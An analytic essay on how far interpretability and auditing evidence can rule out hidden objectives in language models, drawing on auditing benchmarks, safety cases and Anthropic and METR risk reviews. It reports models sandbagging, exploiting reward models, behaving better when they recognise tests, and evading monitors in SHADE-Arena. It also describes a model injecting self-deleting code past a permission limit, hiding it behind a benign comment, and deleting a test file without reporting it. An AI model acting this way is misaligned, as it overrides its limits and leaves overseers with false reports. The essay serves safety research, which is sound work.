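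Anthropic's graphs use different components, but they also depend on the original model. Their attention patterns come from the original model's run on the prompt, and their error nodes add back the difference between that model and the substitute. Both change with every prompt, so a graph for one prompt doesn't supply the attention patterns or errors needed for another.

Bushnaq and colleagues also explain why many successful explanations may never add up to an account of the whole model. Someone could invent a separate component for every prompt in a dataset, designed only to reproduce the model's output on that prompt. Together, these components would be a lookup table, which would reveal nothing about how the model computed its outputs and would be useless for a new prompt. To exclude this, Bushnaq and colleagues require that the parts an explanation treats as unimportant can be removed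 in any combination without changing the output much.

Their own method meets this requirement only partly. They used an algorithm to search for the combination of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal would change the output probabilities most. After 20 steps, the divergence from the original probabilities was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2, a drastic change. They don't yet know how much robustness to such removals is needed before explanations of single prompts can be safely combined. Lindsey and colleagues say that using their graphs to check a model's safety carries a significant chance of missing a problem, so finding none would be only modest evidence that the model is safe.

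## Concluding that something is absent from a model

If an auditor finds no sign of deception inside a model and concludes that there is none, that is an argument from ignorance, which has the form "nobody has found it, so it isn't there". Everyone relies on such arguments, although logic textbooks usually list them as fallacies. A glance into a garage is excellent evidence that it contains no car but poor evidence that it contains no spider, because a glance could easily miss a spider.

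The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *Arguments from Ignorance* (1996), held that many arguments of this kind are reasonable as presumptions. They need the extra premise that if the claim were true, the people looking would know it by now. A more thorough search makes this premise more believable, and anyone who relies on it should be ready to withdraw the conclusion when new evidence appears.

The closed-world assumption is a rule for inferring absence from omission. It treats any statement that a database does not imply as false, so an airline can treat a flight as non-existent if it is not in the timetable. Raymond Reiter formalised the rule in 1978 and showed that it can contradict the database it is applied to. Suppose a school's records state that Ann teaches maths or physics, but not which. The records imply neither "Ann teaches maths" nor "Ann teaches physics", so the rule makes both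 false, which contradicts the records. Backup components in a model can lead to the same mistake. Someone who ablates each of two components alone and sees no effect may conclude that neither contributes, but ablating both together may have an effect.

Elliott Sober (2009) argues in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* that a failed search is evidence of absence when the search was more likely to fail if the thing is absent than if it is present, though the evidence may be negligible. One of his examples, from the physicist Arthur Eddington, is a fishing net with large holes. A catch of only large fish is no evidence that the lake lacks small ones, because any small fish would have slipped through the holes.

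### How far a null result should lower one's estimate

The detection power of a search is the probability that it would have found a property if the model had it. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and that the search never raises a false alarm. With a detection power of 50%, it finds 50 of the hidden objectives and misses the other 50. It also finds nothing in the 900 innocent models. A model in which it found nothing therefore has a 50 in 950 chance of having a hidden objective, or 5.3%. For a prior probability *p* and a detection power *d*, the formula is:

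P(hidden objective | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Detection power | Probability after finding nothing, from a prior of 10% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

A weak search barely changes the estimate, however much work went into it.

False alarms weaken a null result further. If *f* is the probability that the search flags a model when there is nothing to find, the last term in the formula becomes (1 − p)(1 − f). With a detection power of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, a null result leaves a 7.4% probability that there is something to find, instead of 5.3%. If the two rates are equal, a null result is equally likely whether or not there is anything to find, so it provides no evidence either way.

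A second search helps only if it can find hidden objectives that the first one misses. Two searches with a power of 50% each have a combined power of 75% if their misses are independent. If neither finds anything, a 10% prior probability of a hidden objective then falls to 2.7%. If both searches miss the same objectives, their combined power stays at 50%.

### The share explained is a different quantity

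We cannot infer a search's detection power from how much of a model researchers have explained. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the share found at about 3% at most. If those features were a random sample of the model's concepts, any particular concept would have about a 3% chance of being among them. But sparse autoencoders mostly learn concepts that occur often in the text used to train them, so the chance is probably higher for common concepts and lower for rare ones, which could easily include a hidden objective.

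*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier researchers had trained to pursue the objective of exploiting supposed flaws in its reward model, the program that grades responses during training. This training gave the model dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. In earlier work that the paper cites, automated auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents used to plant that objective, but failed with one that had not been trained on them.

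The choice of layer also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes an activation in ordinary sentences and then tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The rebuilt activations account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The descriptions sometimes named the reward-model flaws directly when the researchers trained the tool on a layer just before the middle of the model, but mentioned specific habits and not reward models when they trained it on a layer two-thirds of the way through.

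A concept's feature can also be in the dictionary but stay inactive when it should be active. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined a model's features while it lied in a game. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the deceptive examples, and only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. An auditor monitoring the inactive features would usually have found nothing while the model was lying. Perhaps some of them respond to texts about deception rather than to the act of deceiving.

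Other properties are active only at certain moments or in certain contexts. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, and it sometimes writes that it suspects a test. The natural language autoencoder detected this suspicion less often than the model stated it, apparently because the researchers applied the tool to only 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from responses several thousand tokens long. The tool found no sign of the suspicion even in the tokens next to the statement.

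*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a general result about probes that lose information. Suppose a model's internal state is a pair of numbers and a probe reports only their sum. If two prompts give sums of 4 and 5, the states must be different. If both give 4, the states could be identical, or they could be (1, 3) and (2, 2). Such a probe can prove that the model distinguishes two situations, but it can prove that the model does not distinguish them only if every state the model can produce gives a different output.

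### Nanda's argument and the replies

The usual argument for looking inside models is that their behaviour can be misleading. A sufficiently capable deceptive model could produce whatever answers its testers want, but faking its internal computations would presumably be much harder. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" with a high probability of revealing problems such as a tendency to deceive or to seek power. He said Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

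Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who once shared the view that this was a path to highly reliable safeguards, argued against it in 2025. Nanda accepted that behavioural tests are unreliable, but thought that interpretability had equally deep problems:

- The tools make errors and miss things, partly because models spread concepts across many neurons.
- Nobody knows what is really going on inside a model, so researchers can't tell how close they are to understanding it.
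- Alongside some clean structure, models seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the clean part, but wasn't sure.
- Most of the best results come from toy models or from language models that are no longer the most advanced.
- A capable model might learn to compute in ways the tools can't read.

Nanda thought the hardest problem was proving a negative. Would someone have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before ruling out a mechanism for deception? Nanda was more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but thought that failing to find any would be weak evidence that it was absent.

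Nanda concluded that interpretability should be one layer of defence among several. Probes that need little compute could monitor a model constantly and trigger checks that need more, and even an unreliable tool is useful if it misses different things from the others. Nanda used "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and did not expect behavioural methods to provide that either. The argument was also a forecast about research by humans, and Nanda declined to predict what large numbers of AI systems doing research might achieve.

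One reply was that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% that might contain a mechanism for deception. This is an ingenious way to deal with the closure assumption, because nobody has to show that the remainder is harmless if nobody runs it.

The practical answer was that existing explanations recover far less than 99.9%. According to a participant in the discussion who agreed with the proposal in principle, none accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they addressed. Such gaps can make a model less capable, as happened when researchers put a sparse autoencoder into GPT-4. Another answer was that researchers might not really understand the part they kept, at least as they now use the word. For example, features might not mean quite what their labels suggest, and their exact numerical values could carry information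 that nobody had noticed.

Another reply was that people need to know only whether deception is becoming more or less common from one generation of models to the next, which doesn't require a complete inventory. That question would be easier to answer if the tools detected deception equally well in every generation, but a falling count could also mean that the tools work less well on newer models.

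The later positions are closer together than the original ones. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work, and he again called for a portfolio of methods. On the more optimistic side, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports real progress in auditing models for hidden motives, but adds that the company tries to corroborate what the tool finds before fully trusting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that safety guarantees that depend on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

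### Planting objectives for auditors to find

Researchers can measure detection power only when they already know what there is to find. So they train a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

The first results were encouraging but came from few cases. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 three of four human teams found the reward-model objective described above. The same year, an automated auditor in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found seven of ten planted behaviours. Even if those ten were a random sample from a larger class of behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate across that class would run from 35% to 93%.

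Some audits also include models without the hidden behavior, which makes it possible to count false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trains models, some of which sandbag, meaning they deliberately underperform on tests, and another team tries to identify which ones do. For a clear win, the auditors must be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model is sandbagging, and at most 50% confident that any other model is. They must also present understandable evidence for each accusation. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

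Anthropic ran a blind test of its own auditing process, which Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and included two innocent versions in the test. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each innocent model.

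Without the human, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, and its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged such examples correctly. But the examples were lost in averages and summaries of thousands of conversations, many of which showed minor misbehaviour by innocent models too. The human found the examples by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Detection therefore depended on the whole procedure, including how the evidence was summarised and who read it.

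Three out of three is also a small sample. A procedure that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch three in a row about 5% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues stress that the test covers only models that don't try to conceal sabotage.

### What interpretability tools added

AuditBench is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in a 70-billion-parameter language model, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They trained four versions for each behaviour, 56 models in all, by combining two ways of teaching it (documents describing the behaviour or example conversations) with two kinds of training not to confess. An AI agent could chat with each model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

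The table gives some of the overall success rates. The last column doesn't account for false alarms, which the benchmark can't measure because every model in it contains something to find.

| Tool in addition to chat | Successful runs | What a null result would leave of a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Generating the user's side of a chat, with a helper model | 53.2% | 4.9% |
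| Supplying the start of the response, with a helper model | 51.6% | 5.1% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% | 7.1% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% | 7.9% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. On the easiest models, those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, adding an interpretability tool raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. It made almost no difference for the corresponding models trained on conversations. On the models with the stronger training against confessing, agents with interpretability tools did slightly worse than agents that could only chat.

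These averages don't show some large effects on individual models. For one version of the model that was sceptical about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two tools that use only inputs and outputs. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the interpretability tools helped the agent discover this, but generating the user's side of the chat revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

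Agents can also find a relevant clue and fail to draw the right conclusion from it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but agents still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Agents also spent time on false leads, because models steered towards honesty often admitted to misbehaviour that they did not have.

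The clearest advantage for an interpretability tool comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit of the reward-model objective. Without access to the training data, an automated auditor identified the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of runs when it had the natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% when it had only other interpretability tools or none. The autoencoder did not help the auditor find significantly more of the odd habits, but helped it connect them to a common cause. When the auditor could search only the first-stage training data, which included the documents used to plant the objective, searching worked well by itself and the autoencoder added nothing.

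Going from under 3% to between 12% and 15% is a big improvement for discovering a problem, but it matters very little for ruling one out. A null result from one run would lower a 10% prior probability of a problem to about 9.7% without the tool and to about 8.6% to 8.9% with it.

Auditors can repeat the search. If each run succeeds 12% to 15% of the time, ten independent runs would include at least one success 72% to 80% of the time, but someone would have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones. The success rate comes from repeated audits of a single model, so more runs would measure the tool's power on that model more precisely but would not show how well it works on other models.

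### Are planted objectives easier to find?

Critics of these audits, and Sheshadri and colleagues themselves, object that planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Training a model intensively on one odd behaviour can leave traces throughout its activations, whereas a problem that develops over the whole of training might be more diffuse.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters when detecting a quirk from a model's internals. They trained three harmless quirks into small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each quirk, they used several training methods and adjusted them so that the models showed the quirk about equally often.

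Success rates varied widely even though the behaviour was nearly the same. A tool that answers questions about activations averaged a 41.1% success rate with one broad group of training methods and 16.3% with another. No method was consistently the easiest or hardest across quirks and tools. However, a more realistic method, which mixed the quirk into a normal stage of training, usually produced models among the hardest to read. The tools also tended to work best when the auditor could compare the model with a version from before the quirk was added, and many real models have no such version.

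These models had only about a billion parameters and their quirks were benign, so the percentages may not hold for a large model with a dangerous objective. The variation is still a problem for anyone who wants to use these percentages, because the detection power an auditor reports, whether 41% or 16%, depends partly on how the test models were trained.

Another way to test the objection is to study behaviours that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for surprising responses to ordinary prompts and edit the prompts to find out what caused them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30.

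Karvonen and colleagues then gave a second agent the original conversation and asked it to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three kinds of interpretability tool that had helped with planted behaviours, including sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, did not improve its predictions. The researchers suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept the prompt gives no reason to expect, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt. The tools generally picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them.

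This task differed from finding a hidden objective, so the result doesn't give a detection rate for objectives that arise naturally. A natural objective might, like a planted one, show up where it doesn't belong. But the result undermines the assumption that a tool that succeeds with planted behaviours will also succeed with others.

Screening the test models can make a success rate look more general than it is. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a new method worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had started with 13 models and kept only those that showed the planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to relevant prompts, and much more often than an ordinary model did. They set these criteria in advance, which is reasonable for checking whether a method works at all. However, the perfect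 score doesn't show whether the method works on behaviours that appear in, say, 1% of relevant conversations.

### From planted cases to the model under audit

An auditing procedure that finds a certain share of planted objectives would probably find about the same share of other objectives of the same kind, planted in the same way and expressed about as strongly. To apply that success rate to a model with no planted objective, an auditor must also assume that a naturally arising objective would be just as easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of models because nobody knows which ones best resemble future systems. Such testing makes the assumption more plausible but can't establish it.

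Even tools that find every planted objective can't rule out a hidden one if it might not resemble those that were planted. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% probability that a model has a hidden objective, and thinks such an objective is equally likely to resemble the planted ones or be invisible to the tools. If a search that never misses the first kind finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. Repeating the search won't lower it further, because the first run already ruled out everything the tools can find. The auditor would need a tool that can detect the second kind, or a reason to think that kind is rare.

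## How safety cases and their reviewers have used incomplete interpretability evidence

No existing tool can detect every kind of hidden objective, so a developer arguing that a model is safe has to combine interpretability with other evidence. The developer can organise this evidence in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers wrote safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft long before AI developers adopted them.

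### Claims, evidence and defeaters

The author of a safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "this model will not sabotage our research", and breaks it into narrower claims until each one rests on evidence. A defeater is a reason to doubt some step. Suppose the narrow claim is that a model has no hidden goal, and the evidence is that researchers examined its features and found no sign of one. A critic could raise three different defeaters:

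- *The claim is false.* Another team has found a hidden goal.
- *The evidence is unsound.* The researchers labelled the features wrongly.
- *The evidence is sound but does not support the claim.* The goal might be active only in situations that nobody examined.

The last defeater is a denial of the closure assumption, and null results from interpretability are especially vulnerable to it. The author can respond by collecting more evidence, by narrowing the claim to the situations examined, or by recording the doubt as unresolved.

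How much one doubtful claim weakens an argument depends on how the claims are connected. If a conclusion needs four claims, and each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 66% (0.9⁴). If any one of the four would be enough, and each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are false is 1 in 10,000. Published arguments about AI models tend to be somewhere in between, because they combine several kinds of evidence for one conclusion, with none of it treated as decisive.

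Some of the fullest public examples come from Anthropic. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by the company's deployed models contributing to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

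### Several person-weeks on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, which describes its abilities and safety tests, lists three interpretability tools: sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs, and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Researchers used interpretability to study particular behaviours, to find out whether the model recognised tests, and to compare its internals with those of another version.

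Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February then used this work to argue that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous "coherent" misaligned goals. These are goals that a model would pursue consistently across a wide range of ordinary situations and that could lead it to commit catastrophic sabotage. The argument makes three claims:

1. Models trained by the company's current methods are relatively unlikely to have such goals.
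2. An assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of them. It included simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of early use and outside testing.
3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from an assessment like this one.

Anthropic considered none of these claims sufficient by itself. The third is a closure assumption, which Anthropic stated explicitly and supported with separate evidence. Without it, the second claim would show only that nobody had found anything.

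The report also describes what the internal studies could have missed. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated agents. Anthropic thought it "likely, though not certain" that this work would have caught coherent misaligned goals active in a broad variety of contexts. It did not think the work was likely to catch context-dependent misalignment that was inactive in the contexts studied.

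The chance of missing a misaligned goal depends heavily on how often the goal is active. Suppose researchers examine 20 randomly chosen contexts and always recognise the goal when it is active. They have about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) of missing a goal that is active in a fifth of all contexts, but a 99.8% chance of missing one that is active in 1 context in 10,000.

Anthropic ruled out dangerous coherent goals in Opus 4.6 "with high but not perfect confidence", but it made no closure assumption about narrow misalignment. It assumed instead that the model might have rare forms of misalignment in untested situations and that some of these could matter for sabotage, so it relied on other safeguards to limit the damage.

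Even the conclusion about coherent goals depends only slightly on interpretability. Anthropic wrote that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to assess a model definitively by studying it in isolation. It compared this limit to that of neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out deception in people. The case would probably hold without the person-weeks of internal study, because it also draws on experience with similar models, training methods and behavioural tests.

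Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, exposed gaps in the assessment. It was not designed to test alignment, but it revealed mildly concerning behaviour that Anthropic would not have predicted from its own alignment tests.

### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. In the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model recognised many alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did. Researchers suppressed internal representations connected with this recognition and reran tests. Misaligned behaviour increased in some tests, which suggests that recognising them had improved the model's results.

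Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models, including Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that it offered only to selected partners in April 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview first estimates how often the model recognised a test. Researchers removed conversations whose instructions mentioned evaluation or monitoring, then applied an activation verbalizer (Anthropic's new name for its version of the activation oracle) only to the colon just before each of the model's replies.

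| Turns in behavioural tests | Share |
|---|---|
| No sign that the model recognised a test | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Signs that the model recognised a test | 7.6% |

In most of the turns in the last row, the model's visible text never mentioned the suspicion, so someone reading only the text would have missed it. As a control, the researchers applied the same tool to about 2,700 turns of ordinary coding work inside the company and found signs of the suspicion in seven.

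These figures support the claim that Mythos Preview sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it, but they are a less reliable estimate of how often it does so. Counting the ambiguous turns would raise the share from 7.6% to 17%, and the model could also represent its suspicion of a test at positions the verbalizer did not read. The researchers built a probe for the same purpose, but its results were noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's, so at least one of the two tools must often be wrong.

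Researchers then compared pairs of prompts to find three directions in the activations of an early version of the model. The directions represented recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. They suppressed each direction in turn and used random directions as a control. Suppressing the relevant directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly because the model cooperated more with people who asked for harmful help. Average scores for deception rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. Even with these directions suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without intervention.

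This is useful evidence against one defeater. If the model behaved well only because it recognised tests, suppressing that recognition should have made its behaviour much worse. But the suppression may have been incomplete, since the model could represent that it was being tested in other ways, just as a backup head can take over from an ablated one. It is also unclear whether the method would expose a model that was hiding something, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risk from Mythos Preview, acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that it would. The company had also not used the method in its most realistic tests. It relied mainly on records of real work inside the company, where there was no test to recognise.

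### What internal studies found in Claude Mythos Preview

Researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to look for concerning behaviour during training. They identified features matching concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (scoring well without doing a task as intended). Then they sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% relative to a comparison set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people read the most concerning ones. In one transcript, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, while a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active.

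Such a search misses any concept that is not in both the list and the autoencoder's dictionary. The autoencoder also covered only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through an unfinished version of the model. The audit of Claude 3.5 Haiku showed how much the choice of layer can matter.

A feature's label can also be a poor guide to its effect. In one episode, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials it had not been given. Strengthening a feature for unsafe and risky code made this behaviour less common because the model refused more often, but weakening the feature also reduced it because the model kept to ordinary methods. An auditor who assumed that more activity in this feature meant more danger could therefore be wrong.

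The positive findings are much firmer. In one rare case, an early version of the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it injected code into a configuration file and designed the code to disable itself after running. In a comment, it gave a harmless technical reason for the clean-up. While it ran the clean-up commands, features for strategic manipulation were active and the verbalizer described a "cleanup to avoid detection". The verbalizer can invent details, but here its description matched both the active features and the model's actions. This is good evidence that the early version sometimes represented its actions as concealment, and it requires no assumption about the rest of the model. Anthropic did not observe this behaviour in the final version.

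In another episode, Anthropic discounted a null result because it had other evidence. The model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify test files, and did not mention the deletion in its report. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens in this episode, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That is a reasonable judgement, but the same limitation applies whenever the autoencoder finds nothing and there is no second tool to check it against.

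### From finding nothing to moderate confidence

The risk update explains step by step how Anthropic drew a conclusion from its null results. The assessment had found one worrying tendency, which was that the model sometimes took reckless measures to complete a difficult task. It had found no coherent misaligned goals. That left three possibilities:

1. The model had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk.
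2. It had some and deliberately hid them.
3. It had some, but they did not appear often enough or clearly enough for anyone to detect them.

Anthropic thought the second possibility unlikely because the model did poorly on tests of secrecy. For example, it could not reliably keep a password secret through a long conversation. The third was harder to exclude because no assessment can cover every situation in which people might use a model. Anthropic thought its records of real use reduced this risk, since they probably included opportunities for each kind of harm it was considering. It concluded with "moderate confidence" that the first possibility was correct.

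This argument splits the closure assumption into two claims and supports each separately, which makes it much easier to criticise than a statement that nothing was found. Little of the evidence comes from interpretability. Behavioural tests support the claim that the model could not hide its tendencies, and a sample of real use supports the claim that those tendencies would have appeared.

The third possibility had already occurred in an exercise. Anthropic trained a model to insert bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit did not detect this behaviour. Anthropic disclosed the result and called it consistent with its claim that an audit may miss behaviour that is rare or absent in the situations covered. That is true, but if catching planted models raises confidence in the audit, missing this one should lower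 it, at least for behaviour that builds up over several sessions.

### The August report and METR's reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August covers newer models, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. It claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment in these models is "very unlikely", and supports this with four narrower claims:

| Evidence | How likely it makes such misalignment |
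|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The specific training of these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

Whether these four results justify "very unlikely" depends partly on how independent they are. If each halves the odds and they fail for unrelated reasons, together they cut the odds to a sixteenth of their starting value. The reduction could be much smaller if a model that hid its goals well would produce all four results anyway. Anthropic lists this danger among the report's limitations, which include the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes. It also warns that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

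METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the success of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

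Because that last doubt concerns detection power, the "low" rating is weak evidence by itself. METR's agreement therefore does not confirm Anthropic's evidence about alignment, and it will not necessarily apply to more capable models.

METR agreed mainly because of limited capabilities, so its agreement could stand even if the internal studies turned out to be worthless. Its conclusions neither endorse nor reject those studies specifically, and anyone who cites METR's agreement in support of a particular interpretability result is claiming more than METR did.

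Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 had drawn on a wider range of evidence, including outside research, METR's own measurements of the model's abilities and non-public material from the company (METR, 2026).

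METR's reviews of a different risk, that AI will greatly accelerate research, do not make judgements about interpretability, but they show that a conclusion can be plausible even when the published argument for it is poor. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For the August report, METR had access to extensive non-public data. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

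### Where the wording outran the evidence

These documents contain few clear misuses of interpretability evidence. The limit the February report places on its internal studies fits the evidence, as does the conclusion that an early version of Mythos Preview represented some of its actions as concealment. The problems mostly arise when Anthropic repeats a finding in another section and leaves out a qualification.

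The experiments on test recognition are one example. In its overall assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested "did not show an increase in risk-relevant behavior". The system card had reported moderate increases in misaligned behaviour, including a small increase in deception. Anthropic can defend the sentence because the risk update does not cover deliberate misuse by people and the change in deception was marginal. But someone who read only the overall assessment would not learn that misaligned behaviour had increased, that the experiment used an early version of the model, or that nobody knew whether the method would expose hidden misalignment.

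The same document states that auditing had detected misaligned models in all previous exercises with planted behaviours. A footnote adds that in one exercise the automated auditor missed three of ten behaviours, including one relevant to the risks under discussion. The claim in the main text is accurate if it means that auditors found something in each exercise, but a reader could easily think they found every planted behaviour.

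Outsiders drop qualifications too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a blog post summarising a document with almost the same title, describes the misalignment rating as moving from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's February rating was "very low but not negligible". The omission does little harm here, but it would matter to someone deciding whether the risk deserved any attention.

A more consequential overstatement concerns SHADE-Arena, a behavioural test in which a model has to complete a harmful side task during ordinary work without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 succeeded in 18% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning. The company concluded that a model with similar ability and a genuine hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught", though it also cautioned that the test did not provide strong evidence.

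The conclusion is right for a model that tries repeatedly. If every failure exposes it, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.6% (0.18³). A model that tries once has an 18% chance of success, and it might choose an easier opportunity than average. When researchers prompted Mythos Preview to act only if it was confident of success, the most effective prompt led it to attempt a single SHADE-Arena task, at which it succeeded undetected about 35% of the time. The same prompt made it do worse on another set of tasks, so the result may be a coincidence. Still, it shows why an average over all tasks can be misleading.

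### An argument that needs no interpretability

Google DeepMind's safety case for scheming relies on behavioural tests of this kind. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025) introduces five tests of whether a model can get around oversight and eleven of how well it understands its own situation. It argues that a model that fails them is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming in real use. None of the leading models tested showed concerning levels of either ability.

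This argument works without knowledge of the model's goals, because a model that cannot carry out a harmful plan is safe in this respect even if it has one. But it needs a different closure assumption, that every severely harmful form of scheming requires the abilities tested. It also requires the model to have done its best on the tests. Anthropic says it cannot rule out that Mythos Preview deliberately underperformed on the company's tests of secrecy, because it did not train the model specifically to do well on them.

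Inability arguments also stop holding as models become more capable. An argument that a model has no dangerous goals would not have this weakness, which is one reason to keep working on interpretability even though it currently contributes little to safety cases. For now, a developer who switches from arguing that a model couldn't cause harm to arguing that it wouldn't is replacing evidence from tests with evidence from searches for dangerous goals, and how reliably those searches would find such goals is largely unknown.

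### Confidence without evidence

Safety work can make people more confident that a system is safe without giving them any reason to be. The safety researchers Drew Rae and Rob Alexander call this "probative blindness" in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017). One can check for it by asking whether the work would have produced different results if the system had been unsafe.

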